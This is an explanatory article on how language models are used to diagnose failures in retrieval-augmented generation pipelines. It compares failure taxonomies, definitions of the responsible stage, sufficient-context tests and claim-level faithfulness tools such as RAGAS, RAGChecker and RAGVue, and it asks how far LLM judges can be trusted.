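# Using language models to explain failures in retrieval-augmented generation, and how far the explanations can be trusted

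## What goes wrong in a RAG system, and what does a diagnosis say about it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by searching a collection of documents and having a language model write an answer from the passages found. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. Organisations like RAG because it lets a general-purpose model answer from their own contracts, manuals and policies, which were never in its training data, and because changing a document is far cheaper than retraining a model.

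RAG systems still produce wrong answers, and answers that their own documents don't support. A RAG system is a pipeline of steps that often run as separate services, so a developer who sees a bad answer may not know which step caused it. Developers increasingly ask another language model to find out. The model reads a record of the run, called a trace, and writes a diagnosis that includes the step that failed, usually the reason, and sometimes a suggested change. The diagnosis can read well and still be false, and errors can enter it at several points.

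### One question, from document to answer

*From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alex, who builds a chatbot to answer employees' questions from company documents. An employee asks how many days of parental leave a new employee gets.

A RAG system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. Software first splits each document into chunks, short passages that the system can search individually. In the five open-source pipelines that Naveed and colleagues tested, a chunk held about 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and neighbouring chunks shared 50. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the chunks with their vectors. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Seven Failure Points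 When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* that chunks that are too small leave some questions unanswerable, while chunks that are too large bring noise into the answer.

When the question arrives, up to five more stages run in turn. For the leave question they might go like this:

1. A rewriter, usually a language model, rewords the question so that it searches better, perhaps as "parental leave entitlement for new employees". Some pipelines skip this stage. It earns its place in conversations, where a student may type "Explain this concept further" and only the earlier messages show which concept.
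2. An embedder converts the reworded question into a vector.
3. A retriever compares the question's vector *q* with the chunks' vectors *c*. A common measure is cosine similarity, (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖), which is highest when two vectors point the same way. The retriever returns the *k* closest chunks: with luck the leave policy, probably with some passages on sick leave and holidays.
4. A reranker, also optional, scores the returned chunks for relevance to the question, reorders them and passes on only the best few. Naveed and colleagues allowed up to 64 chunks into this stage and six out of it.
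5. A generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives its instructions, the question and the surviving chunks.

Alex's chatbot answered that the documents did not contain this information. The logs showed that retrieval had worked, and that the generator had received a chunk stating the number of days but had not used it. Alex had suspected the retriever, a natural guess when a system reports that it found nothing.

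Another employee asked what GDPR stands for, and the chatbot answered correctly even though the retriever had not returned the section that defines the term. The generator supplied the answer from its training data. Nobody would complain about that answer, but the same retrieval failure will do damage when someone asks about the company's own procedures, which no training data covers.

These two invented cases show the difference between a failure and a fault. A failure is a bad outcome that someone can see, such as a wrong or incomplete answer. A fault occurs when a stage doesn't do what it should have done, whether or not that makes the answer worse. The leave question produced a failure whose fault was in an unexpected place, and the GDPR question produced a fault but no failure. Such hidden faults are common enough to matter. In the 1,500 ordinary test runs by Naveed and colleagues, more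 than a third of the runs with a faulty stage still ended in a correct answer.

### Correct answers and supported answers

The GDPR answer was correct, but none of the retrieved passages supported it. Correctness and support are separate properties, and all four combinations occur. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a correct, supported answer with a question about the capital of Germany. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (The Star, 2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes two real wrong answers from AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results.

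| | The passages back the answer | The passages do not back the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "The capital of Germany is Berlin", with a passage stating exactly that | The right expansion of GDPR, from training data, after the retriever missed the definition |
| **Wrong** | A journalist ranked first among hot-dog-eating tech reporters, on the strength of his own hoax blog post | "No record" of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, with a link to the page that lists him |

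Many answers fall in the top right cell. For the New York Times, the startup Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91%. Among those accurate answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. So a system can become more accurate while its answers become harder to check. Google objects that the test questions contain errors and do not resemble real searches, and Oumi used its own AI to do the checking, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

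Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) approached the same distinction from the retrieval side in *Sufficient Context*, sorting questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them. When the text was insufficient, the leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. Models also made mistakes when the text was sufficient. Whether an answer is correct is therefore only weak evidence of whether retrieval worked.

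Many papers call an answer "faithful" if the passage supports it. Wallat and colleagues also require the passage to have helped cause the model's statement. A model that learned "Berlin" in training can write the answer first and attach a matching passage afterwards, and the finished text looks the same as if the model had used the passage.

### How researchers have sorted the failures

In an early catalogue from 2024, Barnett and colleagues listed seven "failure points" found in three systems: a reader for research papers, a tutor for university students and a biomedical question-answerer. Four of them are places where the needed information can go missing. It may be absent from the documents, rank too low to be retrieved, drop out before it reaches the generator, or reach the generator but not be extracted. The other three are faults in the answer itself: the wrong format, the wrong level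 of detail, or something left out. The catalogue thus mixes causes with symptoms, which works for a checklist but makes diagnosis harder. *RAGExplorer* (2026) turns the catalogue into an automatic procedure that runs a fixed sequence of checks on each wrong answer and assigns it one primary failure point. For example, a wrong answer counts as "not extracted" only if all the required evidence had reached the generator.

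Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sort errors by stage in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They built a pipeline of the kind companies use, ran it on questions about finance, law and medicine, and described sixteen error types: three in chunking, three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation. Three of their court cases show most clearly why sorting by stage is useful. Each question concerns the prison terms of two defendants, and each answer leaves out one of the terms.

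- The retriever returned chunks about the cases of both M. Cooper and Y. Nelson, but none that contained Nelson's term. This is a retrieval error.
- The retriever did find the chunk with H. Price's eight years, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off. The generator never received it and declared G. Torres's four years the longer term. This is a reranking error.
- The generator muddled the facts about M. Ward and Q. Ruiz, and reported Ruiz's right to appeal where the five-year term should have been. This is a generation error.

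A user would see much the same thing each time. The developer would need a different repair each time.

Some apparent retrieval errors originate earlier, when documents are split into chunks. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the pipeline missed the passage about the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The passage referred only to "the country" because the splitting had separated it from the sentence that named the Philippines, so Leung and colleagues classify the case as a chunking error. At the last stage of the pipeline, the generator can fail to abstain when the documents don't contain the answer. In one case, the documents had no information on whether a company called Green Fields had raised money in December 2018, but the generator asserted that it had raised none.

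Leung and colleagues stress that several types of error often occur together, since an early error leads to later ones, and they had their human annotators pick the earliest stage that went wrong. Even with that rule, the sorting is hard to automate. Their own classifier chose the same stage as the annotators in only 57.8% of cases. The sixteen types also leave out faults in the documents themselves, so they don't cover the hot-dog champion example, where the answer matched its source perfectly.

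Later schemes classify failures differently. Naveed and colleagues add faults in the rewriter and the embedder. *RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) uses 23 narrow categories, each tied to a repair, in four families: abstention, retrieval, grounding (whether the passages back the claims) and generation. The retrieval family includes "evidence ignored", for answers that make no use of relevant chunks, while the generation family includes a nearly identical category, "underused evidence". The parental-leave answer would fit both, so two diagnoses could give the same account of what happened in that run and still assign the failure to different stages.

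Agentic RAG, in which the model decides when and what to search next, needs its own scheme because faulty reasoning can cause a bad search. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a short series of checks to sort failures into four types. A failure is a format error if the answer is right apart from its wording ("27" for "27 years old"), and a reasoning error if the answer is wrong even though the retrieved passages were sufficient. If the passages were insufficient, it is a retriever error when the model had issued a sensible query, and a search error when flawed reasoning had already spoiled the queries, for example by inventing a name to search for. In one case, the question was whether the Pulandian District or Kaiyuan lies further south in China. The system found passages that put Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the northeast, but it answered Kaiyuan.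 This was a reasoning error, so another search was unnecessary.

### The three claims in a diagnosis

Naveed and colleagues show a sample diagnosis from RAGLog, their tool that uses logs to find faulty pipeline stages and doesn't need a known correct answer. A pipeline received a question about a cash flow figure and replied that it lacked the information. RAGLog marked the retriever as faulty, with the explanation that none of the retrieved chunks contained the figure.

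That short verdict contains two claims, a location (the retriever failed) and a reason (no chunk held the figure). Unlike this sample, many diagnoses also include a remedy, which is a claim about what would happen if the developer changed something.

Each claim can be right or wrong independently of the others. In this run the researchers had planted a retriever fault, so the location is correct. The reason describes what was missing from the chunks but not why it was missing, which here was the researchers' tampering. In an ordinary run, the same explanation could apply to a clumsy query, a weak embedding model or a badly split document. Knowing the location narrows down the remedy only a little. For retrieval errors alone, Leung and colleagues suggest rewriting queries, combining keyword search with embeddings, adjusting how many chunks to return, fine-tuning the embedding model and filtering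 by source or section.

Other tools are designed to produce all three claims at once. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) prompts a language model to find the "single, primary point of failure", explain its root cause, and propose a concrete fix. Murugaraj and colleagues generate "repair cards", which name the diagnosed failure, the stage to change, the proposed change, and its expected benefit and cost. For example, a card for noisy retrieval may propose switching on a reranker. A developer has to approve the card before the system tries the change.

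Of the three claims, the one about location most affects where a developer spends the next few hours. *Configuring RAG Systems* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 654 configuration problems reported in ten open-source RAG systems. In a third of them, the symptom appeared in a different stage from the root cause. Bugs took up to 2.83 times as long to resolve when the two were far apart. Many of these problems were crashes and error messages, so the one-third figure may not hold for wrong answers, but developers surely lose time there too when they look in the wrong place.

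### Why developers ask a language model

The obvious alternative is to read the trace, and traces are long. In systems that search and reason repeatedly, *Insights Generator* (2026) puts a single trace at thousands of tokens, and a collection of them at more than a model can take in at one time. Practitioners usually look at a few failed runs and form a hunch. (The size of the collection is a problem for a language model too, of course. It just reads faster.)

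Scores, the other alternative, are easy to compute, but they mostly show that something is wrong without showing where. Murugaraj and colleagues note that noisy passages, a missing second document and unused evidence can all lower the same measures of answer quality. Noisy passages call for a reranker, a missing document for a wider search, and unused evidence for a different prompt or rule for abstaining. *RAGXplain* (2025) tries to address this with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another system's output. The judge explains each score, and *RAGXplain* then condenses the explanations for a whole set of questions into a ranked list of changes.

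People are not especially good at diagnosing these failures. For *RAG Without the Lag*, Romero Lauro, Shankar and colleagues (2025) interviewed six practitioners, one of whom admitted to having no method of evaluation beyond "gut feeling". They then watched twelve experienced engineers build a question-answering system for hospital documents. The engineers consistently checked retrieval first, even when the output pointed to a reasoning error by the language model. The sample is small, but the same habit would have misled Alex over the parental-leave question. The habit is also slow, because on average 71.3% of the settings each engineer changed would, with ordinary tools, have required indexing the documents again, which can take hours.

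## What would make a diagnosis true?

Calling a diagnosis wrong assumes that some other diagnosis would be right. For the parental-leave question, the right diagnosis is clear because only one stage failed. When two stages fail, researchers disagree about which one a correct diagnosis should name. They have mostly debated this for agents, which are language models that act in many steps, so several of the definitions below refer to a step in a long run rather than a stage in a pipeline, but the same reasoning applies to pipelines.

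### Four definitions of the responsible stage

By the simplest definition, a diagnosis is true if it names the earliest stage that went wrong, which is what Leung and colleagues asked their annotators to identify. This requires a standard for what counts as going wrong at each stage, and the choice of standard can change the diagnosis. Naveed and colleagues call a retriever faulty only if none of its chunks contains any information the question needs. In the case of Cooper and Nelson, Leung and colleagues faulted the retriever for missing one of the two prison terms, but it would probably pass under Naveed and colleagues' rule. The fault would then be the generator's, for leaving out something the user had asked for.

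Under a second definition, the responsible stage is the one whose repair alone would correct the answer. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) formalizes this by defining K(τ), for a failed run τ, as the set of steps *t* such that correcting step *t* alone turns failure into success. The decisive step is the earliest member, min K(τ). *DCFA* (2026) defends targeting this step as the most actionable point for a repair.

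But K can have several members, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) chooses the earliest, to match how a benchmark's annotators labelled its cases. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision could still rescue the run, because rerunning an agent from an early step also redraws every later decision, which can make an irrelevant early step look influential. Two researchers could therefore apply much the same test to the same run, and one could name the earliest step in K while the other names the latest.

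K can also be empty, when no single repair works. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with a third definition, based on the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the right output if later steps could adapt. A stage counts as responsible if it belongs to any such smallest set. In practice, *FALAT* mostly uses sets of one because benchmarks label a single step. *SIRCA* (2026) can return several root causes, and for the same reason needs an extra stage to reduce them to one.

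Under the fourth definition, researchers introduce the fault themselves, so they don't have to argue about what caused the failure. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) corrupt one hop of an agentic RAG run and define the truth as that hop, "not a semantic cause" inferred from the final trace.

### When faults overlap

The four definitions usually agree when there is a single, clear-cut fault. They differ when faults overlap, which can happen in two ways that are easy to confuse.

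Suppose the leave policy came back as the last of six chunks, behind five about sick leave, and a weak generator overlooked it. Either a better ranking or a better generator would have fixed the answer, because the failure needed both weaknesses. According to Shah, testing one repair at a time in such a case makes each step look fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the real damage.

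Now suppose the retriever missed the policy altogether, and the generator's instructions were so strict that it refused every question about entitlements. Either fault alone would spoil the answer, so repairing only one still leaves a bad answer, and the same test identifies neither as a cause. An engineer who supplies perfect passages and sees no change would be wrong to rule out retrieval. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which swaps perfect components into a modular investment system, treats the question as "unresolved" when a swap recovers nothing, because a later component that ignores its input will mask any repair upstream.

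Later stages can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Naveed and colleagues planted faults in 634 runs, but language-model judges that were not told about them confirmed a fault at the targeted stage in only 345. Sometimes, for example, the tampering moved the key passage down the ranking, but the generator still received it. Naveed and colleagues therefore count the targeted stage as faulty only if the judges find a fault there. Pothuru and colleagues keep the corrupted hop as the correct diagnosis whenever the final answer is wrong, even if a later hop now carries the bad information.

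### One hundred wrong answers

The choice of definition has a large effect on how many failures are attributed to each stage. In an invented set of 100 wrong answers, a developer reruns each case with perfect passages, then with a better generator, then with both. The letters R and G show whether each definition attributes a failure to retrieval or to the generator.

| What corrects the answer | Answers | Blame the only single repair that works | Blame any repair that works alone | Blame any member of a smallest set |
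|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect passages only | 35 | R | R | R |
| Better generator only | 15 | G | G | G |
| Either one | 15 | none | R and G | R and G |
| Only both together | 25 | none | none | R and G |
| Neither, even together | 10 | none | none | none |
| **Retrieval's share** | | **35%** | **50%** | **75%** |
| **Generator's share** | | **15%** | **30%** | **55%** |

Retrieval's share is 35% if perfect passages must be the only single repair that works. It rises to 35 + 15 = 50% if another single repair may also work, and to 35 + 15 + 25 = 75% if perfect passages only need to belong to a smallest set of repairs that works. Under the same three criteria, the generator's share is 15%, 15 + 15 = 30%, and 15 + 15 + 25 = 55%. The final shares, 75% and 55%, add up to 130% because 40 answers count toward both.

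A tool that must name one stage per failure needs a tie-break rule, which changes the figures again. The earliest-repair rule of *Who Broke the System?* would assign 50 answers to retrieval and 15 to the generator, and leave 35 unassigned. Murugaraj and colleagues check for retrieval failures before generation failures, and record a secondary family when both are present. If both were present in all 40 overlapping answers, that order would make retrieval the primary failure in 75 answers and generation in 15.

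Shah handles this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages what each repair adds across every possible order of repairs. Perfect passages correct 50 answers if they come first and 60 if the better generator is already in place, since the generator alone fixes 30 and both repairs together fix 90. Retrieval's share is the average, 55. The generator corrects 30 answers if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 35. The two shares add up to the 90 fixable answers. On a simulated run with two joint causes, Shah's software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91.

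The even split hides the difference between an answer that either repair would fix and one that needs both, where a single repair achieves nothing. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces the losses of financial agents, also divides the credit evenly when two faults are each sufficient. This is a fair way to assign credit, but a team that can make only one repair still needs to compare 50 with 30, and a team that wants to know how often retrieval is an obstacle needs the 75.

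### The test for sufficient evidence

Rerunning every failure three ways takes a lot of computation, and perfect passages are available only where someone has marked the evidence. Most methods that separate retrieval failures from generation failures instead check whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question. They attribute the failure to retrieval if the passages were insufficient, and to the generator otherwise.

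Joren and colleagues define passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. The test doesn't require a reference answer, and the answer the passages support may be false. When a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, applied the test to 115 deliberately hard cases, it matched human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for a simple search of the passages for the known answer.

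The test has only two outcomes, so passages with half the evidence count the same as passages with none. Under the retriever rule of Naveed and colleagues, by contrast, half the evidence is enough to rule out a retriever failure. When Joren and colleagues used a cheaper model, they split long texts into pieces of 1,600 tokens and rated each piece separately. They accepted the whole text if any one piece was sufficient, so evidence spread over two pieces could count as missing.

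Ambiguous or contradictory passages count as insufficient unless something in them settles the matter. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille does. Failures are harder to assign when passages really conflict. If the retriever returns an old leave policy and a new one, both undated, the test attributes the failure to retrieval, although the problem began when someone left the old policy in the collection. The test goes badly wrong when the passages agree on something false. The hoax post about hot-dog-eating reporters was sufficient evidence by this definition, so the false answer counts as the generator's failure, even though the generator repeated its source accurately.

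Models can also answer some questions from their training, such as what GDPR means. Joren and colleagues found other ways to be right on insufficient passages. A model that guesses on a yes/no question has a 50% chance of being right, and a fragment of the answer may be enough if the model learned the rest in training. If models often succeed without sufficient evidence, its absence can't be the whole explanation when they fail, since they could also have declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, declined 84.1% of the questions when it had no passages and only 52% when it had some. So when an answer based on insufficient passages is wrong, usually the retriever missed the evidence and the generator should have declined to answer, but the test detects only the retriever's fault.

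In the invented example, suppose the passages were insufficient for all 25 answers that need both repairs. The test would classify all 25 as retrieval failures, but fixing retrieval alone would leave every one of them wrong.

### Splitting the blame in experiments

In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) ran a small pipeline 56 times on the same 500 questions, changing the chunk size, the number of chunks retrieved and the reranking, and in some runs replacing chunks with random ones. Muthyam sorts failures into three kinds. In a retrieval failure, no chunk comes from the right source paragraph. In a packing failure, the answer is missing from the text that reaches the generator. In a generation failure, that text contains the answer but the generator still gets it wrong. Muthyam separately counted the questions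 whose answers were lost before any search, which were 23 of the 500 with the smallest chunks and 3 with the largest.

Better retrieval did not steadily improve the answers. The pipeline found the right source for 72.6% of questions with two chunks and 83.4% with five. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference answer (F1), rose from 0.510 with two chunks to a peak of 0.540 with three, then fell to 0.426 with five.

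The most lopsided comparison used chunks of 120 tokens. With three chunks, the answer was in the prompt for 76.6% of questions, and the generator matched it exactly for 49.6%. With five, the answer was in the prompt for 81.8%, but exact matches dropped to 19.6%. By subtraction, generation failures rose from at least 27% of all questions to at least 62%. The generator was the same model both times, and only the number of retrieved chunks changed. Going back to three chunks would undo most of the increase, so these are retrieval failures under the repair definition, even though they count as generation failures under the three-way split.

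Muthyam suggests that longer prompts overload the generator, and mentions truncation as another possibility. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small, old model. Inputs with five chunks averaged 470 tokens, and the set-up cut off anything past 512. The question came after the passages in the prompt, so truncation may sometimes have removed it. With 140-token chunks, F1 rose from 0.322 with four chunks to 0.524 with five, which gradual overload does not easily explain. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence about current models, but the mislabelling could happen in any pipeline.

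Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, used 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had asked the finance ministry, each with an official's answer. They combined three retrievers, two rerankers and two generators into 12 pipelines and had GPT-4o compare the pipelines' answers with the officials'. For 52–56% of the questions, the top 200 results contained none of the laws that the official had cited. Only the top 20 results reached the generator, so for more than half the questions the generator can't have received any of those laws.

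The same judge also assigned causes to the errors, attributing only 26–28% of those in the GPT-4o pipelines to retrieval and nearly all the rest to misinterpretation of the law. The retrieval share seems low given the missing laws, which may be because the judge's prompt included the question and the two answers but not the retrieved passages. The prompt defined a retrieval error as reliance on wrong, irrelevant or non-existent laws, so the judge was in effect assessing the answer's citations. With the other generator, EXAONE-3.5, fine-tuning one retriever's reranker raised the share of errors attributed to retrieval from 37.5% to 59.9%, although the proportion of relevant laws that reached the top 20 barely changed (28.8% to 29.0%).

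Kim and Lee also report a paradox in which finding more of the relevant laws went with worse answers, while ranking them better went with better answers. The ranking result holds up fairly well for GPT-4o, where better ranking went with fewer incorrect answers in all six pipelines. The evidence that finding more laws went with worse answers is weaker. Its association with correct answers was statistically significant in only two of the 12 pipelines, and in four, finding more laws went with more correct answers. Kim and Lee treat the results as associations rather than causal effects.

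### Four tests of trust

Researchers check a diagnosis by comparing it with experts' judgments, with faults they planted, or with whatever actually produced the output, or by trying the remedy. A diagnosis can pass one of these checks and fail another.

Agreement with experts shows that a model can replace a trained person reading the same trace under the same rules. It doesn't show that the person found the cause, because they only read the trace and didn't rerun it. Some of the agreement may also come from shared conventions. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has six written rules for choosing the one root-cause step, and under one of them, the step that introduced an error is always chosen over a checker that missed it. That rule is sensible, but a developer might well prefer to fix the checker. And when two steps could each legitimately be called the root cause and the expert had to pick one, a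 model that picks the other gets no credit.

Researchers who plant a fault in a pipeline know where it is without interpreting the trace, so they can check a diagnosis against it. Shah considers such a check "non-optional" for any attribution method, since an explanation can look plausible even if the method has never been tested on a case with a known answer. Finding the planted faults shows that a diagnoser can detect that kind of damage in that kind of pipeline. But ordinary failures may be subtler or come in pairs, and the best place for a repair may not be where the fault was planted.

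An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the factors that actually produced the output. The direct way to check this is to change a stated factor and see whether the output changes. A diagnosis involves two outputs, the pipeline's wrong answer and the diagnoser's own verdict, and a reason can be true of one but false of the other. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong verdict. If a diagnoser always blamed the retriever and gave that rule as its reason, its explanation would be faithful, but its verdict would be useless because it would be the same whatever caused the failure.

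Developers ultimately want a remedy that works, but a working remedy doesn't prove the diagnosis. Jiao and colleagues found that their system repaired failures more often when it had diagnosed them correctly, but it also repaired a fair number that it had misdiagnosed. A failed remedy doesn't refute the diagnosis either, because a second fault may keep the answer wrong. Language models also vary from run to run, so an answer can become correct by chance, and a fair test compares the remedy with rerunning the system unchanged. The test also requires running the repaired system. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) hold a step responsible if replacing it turns failure into success, but on three of their four benchmarks, including both that involve web search, they predicted the new outcome instead of rerunning the agent.

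## How does a language model show that an answer is unsupported?

Long answers usually mix sentences that the retrieved passages support with sentences that they don't, so a developer learns little about what went wrong from one verdict on the whole answer. Most tools check each claim separately instead. A language model splits the answer into short statements, compares each one with the passages, labels it supported or unsupported, and gives a reason. Anyone who has the passages can then check the labels and reasons by hand.

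### Splitting the answer into claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, described what is probably the best-known version, RAGAS. It uses two prompts. The first tells a model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. The second supplies the passages and asks the model, for each statement, to write a brief explanation and then a yes or no on whether the passages support it. The score, which Es and colleagues call faithfulness, is

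F = |V| / |S|

where S is the set of statements and V contains those that the model judged supported.

Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on 50 questions about recent events. For each question, annotators picked the more faithful of two ChatGPT answers, one written with the relevant Wikipedia text and one without it. RAGAS picked the same answer 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT gave each answer a mark out of ten. The choice was easy, though, because the events were too recent for ChatGPT to know about without the text.

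Newer evidence also favours splitting. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a fact-checker of the same name, which their company sells and which combines the judgments of several models. Of 558 summaries of news articles, 57 were unsupported. GauntletScore caught 33 of them, while one of its component models, which judged each summary as a whole, caught 21. The difference often came from reading a summary one sentence at a time and finding a single wrong detail. However, this strictness also led GauntletScore to reject more supported claims. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71% of the supported ones, against 88% for the component model, and many of those it wrongly rejected seem to have been fair paraphrases.

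### Tracing each claim to a source

A support score doesn't distinguish true unsupported claims from false ones. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) separates them by using a reference answer. It splits the generated answer and the reference answer into claims, then checks each set of claims against the passages and against the other answer. Each claim in the generated answer therefore gets one label for support and another for correctness.

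Suppose an employee asks a chatbot about the terms of parental leave. The reference answer contains five claims: 60 days of leave, a written application, four weeks' notice, no effect on annual holiday, and half pay. The retriever returns two chunks. One, from the current policy, contains the first two claims. The other, from an old policy, gives a notice period of eight weeks. The chatbot then answers with five claims of its own.

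| Claim in the answer | Do the passages support it? | Is it correct? | Where it seems to come from | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employees get 60 days | Yes | Yes | The current policy | No repair needed |
| They apply in writing | Yes | Yes | The current policy | No repair needed |
| They give eight weeks' notice | Yes | No | The old policy | The document collection and the retriever |
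| The leave doesn't reduce annual holiday | No | Yes | The model's own knowledge | The retriever, which missed the evidence |
| The leave is fully paid | No | No | Invention | The generator, or the retriever if it missed the evidence |

RAGChecker divides each count by the number of claims in the answer:

- **Support** (faithfulness) is 3/5.
- **Errors taken from passages** (noise sensitivity) are 1/5.
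- **The model's own knowledge** (self-knowledge) is 1/5.
- **Invention** (hallucination) is 1/5.

The share of correct claims is also 3/5, but those are not the same three claims as the supported ones.

RAGChecker uses the claims in the reference answer to work out whether the retriever or the generator caused the invented claim about pay, which the answer's scores don't settle. *Claim recall* is the share of reference claims that the retrieved passages contain, here 2/5. *Context utilization* is the share of those retrieved claims that reached the answer, here 2/2. A further measure, *context precision*, is the share of retrieved passages that contain any reference claim, here 1/2. The generator used every relevant claim it received, but the retriever missed three out of five, so the retriever is the first thing to repair.

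Suppose the current policy's chunk had also included the half-pay figure. The answer and its four scores would stay the same, but claim recall would rise to 3/5 and context utilization would fall to 2/3. The invented claim about full pay would then suggest a fault in the generator, which was given the right figure and didn't use it.

Ru and colleagues ran RAGChecker on eight RAG systems and 4,162 questions. Depending on the system, 26–37% of all claims were errors from chunks that also contained correct information, while 3–10% were inventions. If these counts are right, misread or misleading passages are a much bigger problem than invention. But some of the errors are probably harmless extra detail, because RAGChecker counts a claim as wrong whenever the reference answer doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't separate claims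 the reference contradicts from claims it doesn't mention.

They also compared RAGChecker's overall scores with human preferences between the two answers in each of 280 pairs. The scores correlated with the human preferences at 0.62, not far below the 0.70 between two human annotators. This supports RAGChecker as a measure of answer quality, but it doesn't test whether RAGChecker traced each error to the right stage.

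That tracing depends on many individual labels. On a separate benchmark, the model Ru and colleagues used as their checker labelled 72% of claims correctly when the passages were noisy. At that accuracy, if mistakes were independent, it would get all five support labels in the leave example right about 19% of the time (0.72⁵).

### RAGVue

Reference answers are expensive to write, and a deployed system has none for a new question. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026), in *RAGVue*, do without them. An LLM judge first lists the "aspects" of a question, the separate points that an answer has to address. For the leave question these might be length, application, notice, holiday and pay. The judge then checks which aspects the passages cover:

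Retrieval coverage = (aspects that at least one passage supports) / (all aspects)

A second formula scores the answer:

Strict faithfulness = (supported claims) / (supported claims + hallucinated claims)

A partly supported claim counts as hallucinated, and names and dates must match the passage exactly. These rules catch small errors, but they could also make a chunking fault look like an invention by the generator. In the typhoon example from Leung and colleagues, the passage referred only to "the country", so a claim naming the Philippines would presumably fail the test.

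RAGVue also scores the relevance of the passages and the relevance, completeness and clarity of the answer, and it attaches an explanation to each score. Finally, it can repeat any measurement with different judge models or settings and report how far the resulting scores *s* agree:

Judge agreement = 1 − (highest *s* − lowest *s*)

If three judges give an answer 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, their agreement is 0.8. A low value is a useful warning, but a high value is less informative because judges can share a mistake or reach the same score for different reasons. If two judges each reject two of the five claims in the leave example, but not the same two, both give 0.6 and their agreement is 1. This can easily happen in practice. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared a cheap claim-checking model with a leading language model and found that they tied on accuracy but made different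 errors. Adding a judge can never raise the agreement score, so a panel of five will tend to look less reliable than a panel of two.

Murugaraj and colleagues report no agreement results of their own. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same answers for faithfulness. Their scores were within 0.10 of each other in 66% of cases, so agreement by RAGVue's formula was below 0.9 in the other 34%.

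To compare RAGVue with RAGAS, Murugaraj and colleagues built 100 synthetic items from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. They generated five answers per question: ideal, partial, unclear, off-topic and hallucinated. They used StrategyQA's own supporting facts as the passages instead of running a retriever. Average faithfulness was 0.52 under RAGAS and 0.40 under RAGVue's stricter rule. RAGVue's scores had a standard deviation of 0.492, which is what 40 ones and 60 zeros would produce. RAGVue therefore seems to have scored each answer as wholly supported or wholly unsupported, so the comparison barely tested its claim-by-claim scoring.

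Murugaraj and colleagues base their argument that RAGVue diagnoses failures better mainly on three examples. In one, the question is whether the members of the band The Police could perform lawful arrests, and the answer is "yes", with an admission that there is no strong evidence. RAGAS gave this answer a middling faithfulness score of 0.5, while RAGVue gave it 0. But RAGAS also has a groundedness score, which was 0 in all three examples and had a correlation of 0.94 with RAGVue's strict faithfulness across the 100 items. RAGAS therefore detected the same problem, but in its groundedness score rather than the faithfulness score that Murugaraj and colleagues discuss.

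RAGVue's retrieval scores are harder to interpret. Murugaraj and colleagues attribute the Police failure to the generator because every passage was relevant. Yet retrieval coverage for the same item was 0.33, which would normally mean that the passages lacked two thirds of the information needed to answer the question. No retriever was run, and the passages were facts chosen to support the reference answers, but coverage still averaged only 0.50 over the whole set. Perhaps those facts leave out steps that people take for granted, but a developer who saw that average would probably start by trying to fix the retriever.

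RAGVue's diagnoses have not been validated against human labels. Murugaraj and colleagues knew which kind of answer they had generated in each case, so they could have measured how accurate the diagnoses were, but they report no such figure. RAGVue is a reasonable way to organize evidence about a failure, but its diagnosis of which stage caused the failure has not yet been tested.

### How often judges are right

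How well models appear to check claims depends heavily on where a benchmark's errors come from. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) uses 144 small handwritten test cases, each with a known correct verdict. In some of them the passages contain absurd information, to test whether the judging model relies on the passages rather than on prior knowledge. GPT-4 passed 92% of the tests of support, compared with 95% for human annotators and 74% for Llama 3 70B, the best open model of the time.

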